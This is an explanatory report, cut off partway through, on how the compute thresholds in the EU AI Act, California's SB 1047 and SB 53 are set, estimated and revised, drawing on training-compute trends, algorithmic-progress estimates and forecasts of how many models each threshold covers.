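# How compute thresholds can be changed under the EU AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53

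## What a compute threshold does, and what it means for one to rise

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an AI model take on duties that other developers do not have. The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, set one at 10^26, as does SB 53, the lighter California law that followed in 2025. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as developers train larger models, and each of the three texts has a review clause for revisiting the number or the related definitions after enactment. The clauses differ considerably in who may act and how. They also differ in whether the threshold can realistically rise, which would free some models from the duties, or whether the law is more likely to reach further every year.

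### Training compute and how developers estimate it

Training a model takes a vast number of small arithmetic steps on specialised chips. Each addition or multiplication of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations that go into a model. Even specialists confuse this total with a speed. A summary of SB 1047 on Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington's blog, gave the bill's threshold in operations "per second", and so did *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws on advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. A threshold in operations per second would be a limit on hardware, not on training compute.

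In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one chip performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week, so a developer would need about 53,000 of them to reach 10^25 operations in that time, and ten times as many to reach 10^26.

Chips never hold full speed throughout a real training run. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, therefore assumed that Nvidia's newer H100 chip would deliver 40 percent of its maximum of roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a chip performs 2.88×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million at $2 an hour. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, added 50 percent for bugs and failed runs and arrived at about $104 million for 10^26 operations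 and $10.4 million for 10^25, at 2024 prices.

The hardware-based method multiplies chips, hours and achieved speed, while the parameter-based method starts from the model's design. A common rule of thumb for standard language models is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training data). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, just over the EU threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that developers report both figures, since a large gap between them may point to a false declaration.

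A regulator can also change who has duties without changing the threshold itself, by changing which compute counts toward it. Recital 111 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede its articles, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as the main training run. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Heim and Koessler proposed counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to it. By 2025 that assumption no longer held for every model. Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developer had spent about 20 percent of its compute after the main run.

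### Why lawmakers count operations

Compute is attractive as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, so duties can begin early enough to prevent harm. Capability tests can't begin until there is a model to test. Compute also correlates with performance, a relationship researchers describe with scaling laws. Because ten times the operations cost roughly ten times as much, a high threshold exempts small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler add that cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

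Lawyers also like numerical thresholds because they provide certainty. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers too unsure whether a law applied to them, though it also urges care in choosing what to measure.

Compute is only a rough measure of danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, but each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Better algorithms make compute an even less reliable guide, because they let developers get the same capability from fewer operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations therefore corresponds to more capability in 2026 than it did in 2023, even if nobody has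 changed it.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began as a temporary default in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about their most powerful models. Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models the reporting rules would cover, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update that definition regularly "as needed" (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary issued a definition, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Secretary had broad power to raise or lower the 10^26 figure.

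The 10^26 threshold in President Biden's order exceeded the training compute of every model then known. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler still found no model that a developer had officially reported as reaching it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's own order of June 2026 instead uses a classified process to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, with voluntary review before release. By then, state bills were also using 10^26. SB 1047 had copied it, and CSIS traces the high thresholds common in American bills to Biden's order.

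The EU's number is harder to trace. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the systemic-risk tier that uses it was introduced in the political agreement of 8 December 2023, which drew on guidance from the Commission and proposals by Spain, then holding the Council presidency. Erben and colleagues can only infer why negotiators chose 10^25, but they think it was probably meant to cover models as capable as the most advanced ones at the time.

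This fits what observers said at the time. In a statement that same month, Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high, knowing of only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above it. Three months later, by contrast, Clark predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than its drafters had planned, since many had already spent more than $10 million on a training run.

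The American threshold is ten times the EU threshold because the two had different aims. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier, meaning the largest models in existence, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The EU threshold covered models at the frontier, while the American one was meant for models beyond it, which nobody had yet built. Both were chosen relative to the frontier, so both lose their original meaning once it moves.

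### What each law attaches to its number

Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider can try to show that the model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as belonging to it. Both the presumption and the power to designate remain in the version of the European Commission's *Article 51* consolidated on 27 July 2026, after amendments to other parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover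 or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

SB 1047 would have applied to any "covered model", one that exceeded both a compute threshold (10^26 operations) and a cost threshold ($100 million of computing power). Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely, write a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and then convened a group of experts to work out a different policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025).

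SB 53 came out of that work. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A "large frontier developer", whose revenue together with that of its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, as Covington's lawyers explain in a later post on Inside Global Tech. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's shutdown requirement or compulsory audits.

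### A rising number and narrower coverage

A threshold is a number in a legal text. Coverage is the set of models or developers that have duties at a given time. The two can move in different directions, as a made-up market of five models shows.

| | Training compute today (FLOP) | After every model's compute quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5×10^24 | 2×10^25 |
| Model B | 2×10^25 | 8×10^25 |
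| Model C | 8×10^25 | 3.2×10^26 |
| Model D | 3×10^26 | 1.2×10^27 |
| Model E | 2×10^27 | 8×10^27 |
| Number above a 10^25 line | 4 | 5 |
| Number above a 10^26 line | 2 | 3 |
| Number above a 4×10^25 line | 3 | 4 |

Between the two columns nobody changes the law, yet each of the original lines gains a model. The 10^25 line now takes in Model A, which is still the smallest of the five. To cover four models again, the line has to rise to 4×10^25, by the same factor as the models themselves. (In so small a market any line from 2×10^25 to just under 8×10^25 would also do it, but only 4×10^25 leaves every model where it stood in relation to the line.)

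Suppose the regulator chooses a smaller increase and raises the threshold by half, to 1.5×10^25. All five models are still above it, so coverage grows from four models to five, as it would have if the threshold had not changed.

Coverage should therefore be compared with what it would have been under the unchanged rule. It narrows when fewer models have duties than would have had them under the old threshold. By that test, raising the threshold to 4×10^25 narrows coverage by one model, even though the number of covered models is the same this year as last year.

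Coverage can widen in several ways. Lawmakers or regulators can lower the threshold; for example, a threshold of 4×10^24 would cover all five models today. They can also add another way for a model to be covered, as the EU does with designation, which could bring in Model A while the threshold stays at 10^25. (An extra condition that a model must meet as well as the compute test, like the cost test in SB 1047, narrows coverage instead.) The least visible way is for models to grow while the threshold stays the same. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the unchanged EU threshold within months.

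Lawmakers could have chosen a threshold that adjusts automatically, as Heim and Koessler describe, for instance one set at a tenth of the largest training run to date. In the five-model market, this threshold would be 2×10^26 today and 8×10^26 after the largest run quadruples, and it would cover two models both times. All three laws instead start from a fixed number and rely on people to update it.

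Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, it should rise as those models use more compute. If it is meant to cover every model above some level of capability, it should probably fall, because better algorithms reach that level with less compute. Other considerations mostly favour raising it. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are fairly harmless, society may build defences against them, and cheaper chips may bring small developers over the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that a regulator can examine only so many models properly. But raising the threshold to save work does not show that the models below it are safe, and Heim and Koessler say plainly that raising it merely because compute has become cheaper means accepting more risk.

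A review clause therefore has to settle more than the threshold's next value. The answers to five questions show how each of the three clauses does this.

- Who acts? An agency that can change the number itself is in a very different position from one that can only advise a legislature.
- By what steps does a proposal become law, and who can stop it on the way?
- Under what standard must the decision be made? An instruction to follow the frontier points upwards, while one about constant risk may point down.
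- Within what limits? A clause may open the compute number to change and leave a cost or revenue test fixed, in which case changing the number may achieve little.
- What follows from inaction? The old number may simply stay in force while models grow past it, or the law may have no working threshold until someone sets one.

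## What happens to coverage when the number stays fixed

If nobody uses a review clause, the threshold stays at 10^25 or 10^26 while training runs grow and methods improve. Larger training runs are a reason to raise the threshold, and better methods are a reason to lower it. Both trends are fast, but researchers have measured the growth in training runs far better than the improvement in methods, which matters to anyone who has to justify a new number.

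### The growth of the largest training runs

Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps databases of AI models. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In an overview of its findings, Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year. At the central rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months and takes about 17 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds.

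Training costs have risen more slowly than training compute, by 3.5 times a year. Cheaper chips explain much of the difference. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49 percent more computing performance each year, which would also have allowed increasingly large training runs to fall below SB 1047's cost threshold.

An average since 2020 can hide a recent pause. In September 2025, an article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page reported that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training (the stages after the main run) with a smaller model. According to the article, GPT-6 would probably reverse this. The largest run in Epoch AI's overview is still xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations. Larger runs have probably happened since, but a regulator tracking the frontier would need better figures than the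 public ones.

### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

Researchers express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. The term "algorithmic" loosely includes gains from better training data.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a scale on which old and new models could be compared, because most tests become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

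C = k log F + b

where k is the capability a developer gains by scaling up compute with unchanged methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by some amount in a year, log F can fall by that amount divided by k with no loss of capability. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the three families gave very different values of k, and the resulting estimates run from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

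Other estimates vary just as widely. The most cited older one, from 2024, is a factor of 3 a year. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the models that had reached each capability level with the least compute so far. This method is intuitive but can go badly wrong with few data points. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI's February 2026 review of the evidence, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that means a factor of 5^12 a year. The review's best guess, with post-training included, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though it cautions that this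 guess might be partly arbitrary.

These estimates may not apply to models of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed well-known innovations from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. An earlier study had estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In small models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after including innovations they had not tested. Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that improve efficiency only at large scale: the move to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Their largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, so applying the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation.

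Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also studied small models, trained with up to 10^19 operations. They tested different combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and found a 12-fold efficiency gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold over six years. That is a little under 2-fold a year, far below the estimates for large models.

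If efficiency gains are smaller at smaller scales, a threshold that tracked a constant capability would have to fall by less each year as it got lower, though nobody can yet say how much less.

The estimates may also already be out of date. OpenAI recently published how well 13 of its models predict unseen code before post-training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either more compute or better methods could explain the faster decline. If better methods account for much of it, a factor of 10 a year is too low for 2026.

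### Where each trend would put the threshold

The next table shows how the EU's threshold would have changed if it had been moved every year from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on 10^25 FLOP. It uses the central rates, which are fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs and a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability.

| | Threshold that tracks the largest runs | Threshold that tracks a constant capability |
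|---|---|---|
| Yearly change | × 5 (range 4 to 6) | ÷ 10 (range 2 to 50) |
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| December 2024 | 5×10^25 | 10^24 |
| December 2025 | 2.5×10^26 | 10^23 |
| December 2026 | 1.25×10^27 | 10^22 |
| Range for December 2026 | 6.4×10^26 to 2.2×10^27 | 8×10^19 to 1.25×10^24 |

Depending on which of the two aims it followed, SB 53's threshold would go from 10^26 in January 2026, when the law took effect, to either 5×10^26 or 10^25 in January 2027. After three years, the two possible thresholds would differ by a factor of about 100,000.

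The left-hand column is uncertain by a factor of about three, which a regulator could tolerate, but the right-hand column is uncertain by a factor of more than 10,000. Its central values would be hard to administer even if they were right. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 models above 10^23 operations as of May 2025, so a threshold at that level would have covered hundreds of models, most of them far from the frontier.

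Still, the trend behind that column affects which models a fixed threshold covers. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations in December 2026 has the effective compute of a 10^28 model built with 2023 methods. If it only doubles every year, the low end of the February 2026 estimate, the equivalent is still 8×10^25. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, used about 5×10^25. A developer can therefore probably build a model today that stays below the EU's threshold but outperforms every model its negotiators had in mind.

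That calls for a lower threshold only if such a model is dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute than it specifies. Nobody has shown that a model of 2023 capability is that dangerous. The argument is stronger for any capability that regulators later come to consider dangerous, because the compute needed to reach it will start falling too.

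### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025. It puts only two of them above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. In spring 2026, both 12 and "over 30" were cited as the number of models above the EU threshold. The 33 models come from 12 developers, so the lower figure may be a count of developers.

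Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 is itself uncertain. Developers often don't publish enough information to calculate compute directly, so Epoch AI infers it from test scores for many models, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and six of the models are within 20 percent of the threshold. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they are above it. It also counts a base model and its later variants as one model, while a regulator might count them separately.

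In Epoch AI's data, the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from 4 at the end of 2023 to 24 a year later, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 by mid-2025. The first model above 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3, came out in February 2025.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the count to the end of 2028. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1 times a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with weights they acknowledge are subjective. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest accounted for around 90 percent of training compute. The largest run's share varied between 5 and 50 percent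 across 1,000 simulations.

| | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. Each fixed threshold covers more new models every year, while a threshold tied to the largest training run covers about 15 each year.

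The forecast for 10^25 has held up through mid-2025, when Epoch AI's list of models ends. The simulations gave 23 models for the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. Linear interpolation between the forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34 models for mid-2025, and the list had 33. For 10^26, the same method gives three or four models and the list had two, a difference too small to mean much.

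Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast starts from investment in the largest training run instead of total compute. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts used the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. The database covers only "notable" models, so both forecasts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

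The number of models with legal duties may differ from both forecasts. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU doesn't regulate models offered only elsewhere, such as those available only in China, and that some developers may keep a model off the EU market to avoid the rules. But companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own. Epoch AI nonetheless concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

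### Capability that the operation count misses

Both trends assume that training compute still tracks capability reasonably well once methods are held constant. Several developments have loosened that link.

Reinforcement learning is one of them. After the main run, a developer has the model attempt tasks and rewards good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after the main run. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The operations spent on it do count towards SB 53's threshold, but a modest number of them can improve a model a great deal. According to the February 2026 review, early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on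 some science and mathematics tests. On those tests, a model trained with 2×10^24 operations could match an older kind of model trained with 2×10^25.

It is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning alone. Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers changed several things in the same few months, including the compute a model uses when it answers. One of the four measures it examined, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

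In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Counts of training compute usually include only the small model's own run. Training on synthetic data, which is written by another model, can also leave compute uncounted, although recital 111 of the AI Act partly addresses this by counting the operations that generate the data. Distillation helps a developer catch up with a stronger model but not overtake it. It therefore does little to weaken a threshold meant to cover frontier models, but much more to weaken one meant to cover models with a particular dangerous capability.

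Training compute does not include inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as models above it, and so "threatens to break this entire approach". It also acknowledges that the gains level off. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual inference compute might not be able to make good use of most of it.

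Adding inference to the count would create a new problem, because whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend partly on how people used it. The same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another, and the developer could not know this before release. As a possible fix, the paper suggests that lawmakers keep 10^26 for the main training run and add a second, lower threshold.

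### The dispute over compute as a filter

The best-known case against compute thresholds is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker. As quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk is poorly understood and changes quickly, so a fixed number in law is "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler, also writing in 2024, accepted much of the premise but rejected the conclusion, because compute can serve as a first filter and other tests can then decide what duties a model should have. They thought it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, since regulators can use both. They also wanted more research on effective compute, which they thought highly promising, and on the trends that should govern updates to the threshold.

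Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a filter than picking out a harmless one. Picking out a harmless model wastes some of the regulator's and the developer's effort, but closer inspection can correct the mistake. A missed model doesn't get that inspection. When the threshold stays fixed, growth in training compute mostly leads to harmless models being picked out, while algorithmic progress mostly leads to dangerous ones being missed. Heim and Koessler's defence therefore works well for a threshold that has become too low for the frontier. It works less well for one that has become too high for a given capability, unless the law can reach smaller models in another way, as the EU can through designation.

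Later work has mostly strengthened Hooker's premise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning as ways for capability to grow without much counted compute. *The Closing Window* considers a future in which a single consumer chip might be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and predicts that compute-based rules would then become unworkable. Kumar and Manning are closer to Heim and Koessler. They would keep compute as the first filter, and either lighten the duties on less risky models while regulators build capacity, or take some models out of scope.

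Replacing compute with another simple number doesn't obviously help. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies base voluntary limits partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error a model has after its main training run. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the data but objected that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Operation counts are better in this respect because they can include the operations that reinforcement learning uses.

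Hooker's criticism is strongest against a number that nobody updates, so it is as much an argument for a working review clause as an argument against thresholds. But a review can only correct the number, and can't make compute a good measure of risk.

### A threshold that moves by formula

Kumar and Manning sketch how a threshold tied to the largest training run might work. At the start of each quarter, the regulator would look up the largest model trained so far. Any model trained during the next three months would be covered if it were at least a tenth as large.

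The main gain from a threshold that moves with the frontier is a steady workload of about 15 new models a year, though the 90 percent interval of 6 to 35 is wide. The threshold would also keep up even if the responsible agency were short of staff or under pressure from the companies it regulates. Nobody would have to reopen the law to update the number, because the rule would stay the same.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest known model's training compute, though, would make it harder for a developer to tell whether the law covers its model. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known model in January 2025 was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5×10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5×10^24. Grok-3 came out in February and would have raised the threshold to 4.6×10^25 from April. The developer of a model with GPT-4o's training compute, 3.8×10^25, would therefore have had duties if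 it had trained the model in the first quarter but none if it had trained the same model in the second, because a competitor had released a larger one.

A developer needs to know only its own compute under a fixed threshold, but under the relative rule it also needs to know how much compute was used to train the largest model. The company that trained that model may regard the figure as a trade secret, and outsiders can easily misjudge it by a factor of two. A training run that lasts several months could also begin under one threshold and end under another. Lawmakers could fix much of this by having the regulator verify and publish the figure each quarter, and by judging each run by the threshold in force on the day it began. They would then depend on an agency again, but only for a measurement.

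The threshold could also follow a schedule fixed in advance, for example multiplying by five every January. Developers could then work out years ahead whether they would be covered, without knowing anything about their competitors. But the schedule could drift away from the real frontier. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth runs from four to six times a year, which over five years comes to about 1,000-fold at the low end and nearly 7,800-fold at the high end. A schedule set at the wrong end would therefore be off by a factor of almost eight after five years.

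Both kinds of formula raise the threshold, so a model can drop out of coverage without becoming any less capable. Kumar and Manning therefore say that the choice between fixed and relative thresholds depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A formula that kept the threshold at a constant level of capability would need an agreed rate of algorithmic progress, and the best current guess is a factor of 2 to 50 a year.

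## The EU AI Act: the Commission's power to amend the 10^25 presumption

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, raise or lower the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that alters non-essential parts of a law without a full round of legislation. The Act sets no formula or schedule for these changes. If the Commission raises the threshold, some models below it may stay in the systemic-risk tier, because the threshold only creates a presumption and a model can belong to the tier on other grounds.

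### What Article 51(3) allows

Article 51(3) imposes a duty on the Commission, which "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds. The wording is weaker in the European Commission's *Article 52*, under which the Commission "is empowered to adopt" delegated acts on the criteria for designating models. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, an analysis from the law firm Pinsent Masons, accordingly treats updates to the threshold as a statutory duty. The Commission describes its position more loosely. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that it is "empowered" to adjust the thresholds, and its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from earlier that year, states that it "may update" the figure.

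In any case the duty is conditional. It applies only "when necessary", and the Act leaves the Commission to judge when that is.

The Commission may amend "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2". Paragraph 2 contains the 10^25 figure, but paragraph 1 contains no number, only the condition that a model have "high impact capabilities" or something equivalent. The most likely explanation is that the Commission may set a number for that condition, such as a test score, since the same sentence lets it "supplement benchmarks and indicators". In its questions and answers, the Commission mentions adjusting the compute figure, adding further thresholds, or both. A new threshold that was sufficient on its own could widen coverage even if the Commission raised the compute figure in the same act.

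Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" the threshold, which allows it to raise or lower the figure. Article 2(13), one of the 2026 amendments, is more restrictive. It lets the Commission limit some requirements for certain high-risk AI systems, but only if this "does not reduce the overall level of protection" (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, an online copy of the official text from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit). Article 51(3) has no such condition. To raise the threshold, the Commission would have to show that the new figure meets the requirement to "reflect the state of the art", but not that it protects the public as well as the old one did.

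The requirements of that standard depend on the purpose of the tier. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the bar rises whenever a more capable model comes out. The Commission says in its guidelines that the definition does not refer to a fixed level of capability. In its questions and answers, it says an update would aim to keep singling out the most advanced models, and it acknowledges that society may adapt to stronger ones. The Commission has therefore chosen to track the most advanced models, which calls for raising the threshold as long as the largest training runs keep growing.

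### Which way the examples point

The legislators gave two examples of developments that might justify a change: algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware.

If a regulator wants to keep covering the same capabilities, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold. They are a weaker reason if the standard is tied to the most advanced models. Suppose the most advanced model of one year took 10^26 operations to train, and over the next year methods become ten times as efficient while the largest training run grows fivefold. A developer could then match the earlier model with 10^25 operations, but would need about 5×10^26 to match the new most advanced model, because that model also uses the better methods. The compute needed to match the most advanced model therefore grows only as much as the largest run does.

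The gain doesn't cancel out if some developers have better methods than others. A developer whose methods are five times as efficient as the leader's can use 10^26 operations to match a model the leader trained with 5×10^26, and a threshold just below the largest run would miss the more efficient model. The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier made a similar point in 2025 when he told Out-Law that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Regnier also said that many models were probably above the threshold. Out-Law pointed out that the Commission could respond to DeepSeek by lowering the threshold, or to the number of models by raising it.

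Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, if it is a reason to change it at all. It doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable, but it lets more developers afford to train one. More models then exceed the threshold, and a smaller share of them are among the most advanced. Heim and Koessler object to raising a threshold merely because compute is cheaper, but their objection supports keeping the figure unchanged rather than lowering it.

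Recital 111 of the AI Act calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" and says it should be adjusted to reflect "technological and industrial changes". Article 51(3) mentions only technological changes; industrial changes could plausibly include growth in the number of large models. The recital also says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of capability and systemic risk. By that standard, the Commission should raise the threshold if most models above it are old and harmless, since crossing it would then predict little, and should lower it or add a benchmark if dangerous models are common below it. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't impose a duty by itself, so the Commission isn't obliged to make either change.

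Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold tenfold and would lower it only as a last resort. They would rather use the Act's other tools for small but capable models. A lower threshold would also catch older models that have since fallen behind. To exclude those, the Commission might have to add a condition about when a developer built the model.

### No date for a review

The Act sets dates for reviewing several of its provisions, but not the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of prohibited practices. By 2 August 2028, it must report on the transparency rules, among other things, and evaluate the AI Office, its department for supervising general-purpose models. Its report on the whole regulation is due a year later and could cover the threshold,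 but doesn't have to. In an FAQ, the European Commission (2025) says it can adapt both the high-risk uses and the compute threshold, but mentions a compulsory yearly review only for the high-risk uses.

The AI Office monitors the market continuously, according to the Commission's questions and answers, but this monitoring creates no deadline for amending the threshold. If the Commission does nothing, the 10^25 presumption stays in force indefinitely.

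Parliament and the Council left the Commission's power over the threshold unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and its preamble in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) describes the changes as targeted and meant to solve implementation problems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. It postpones the duties for high-risk systems and bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, but it leaves Articles 51, 52 and 112 and Annex XIII as they were. It also amends Article 97, which contains the procedure for delegated acts, but only to add two new powers, both about high-risk systems.

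One change that may matter indirectly is that the regulation entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, subject to the EU's budget procedure. Limited capacity is one of the main arguments for a higher threshold, and that argument would be weaker if the office got enough staff.

### From a draft to a binding figure

To raise the threshold to 10^26, for example, the Commission would first have to consult experts from every member state under Article 97 of the AI Act, though it would not need their consent. It normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.

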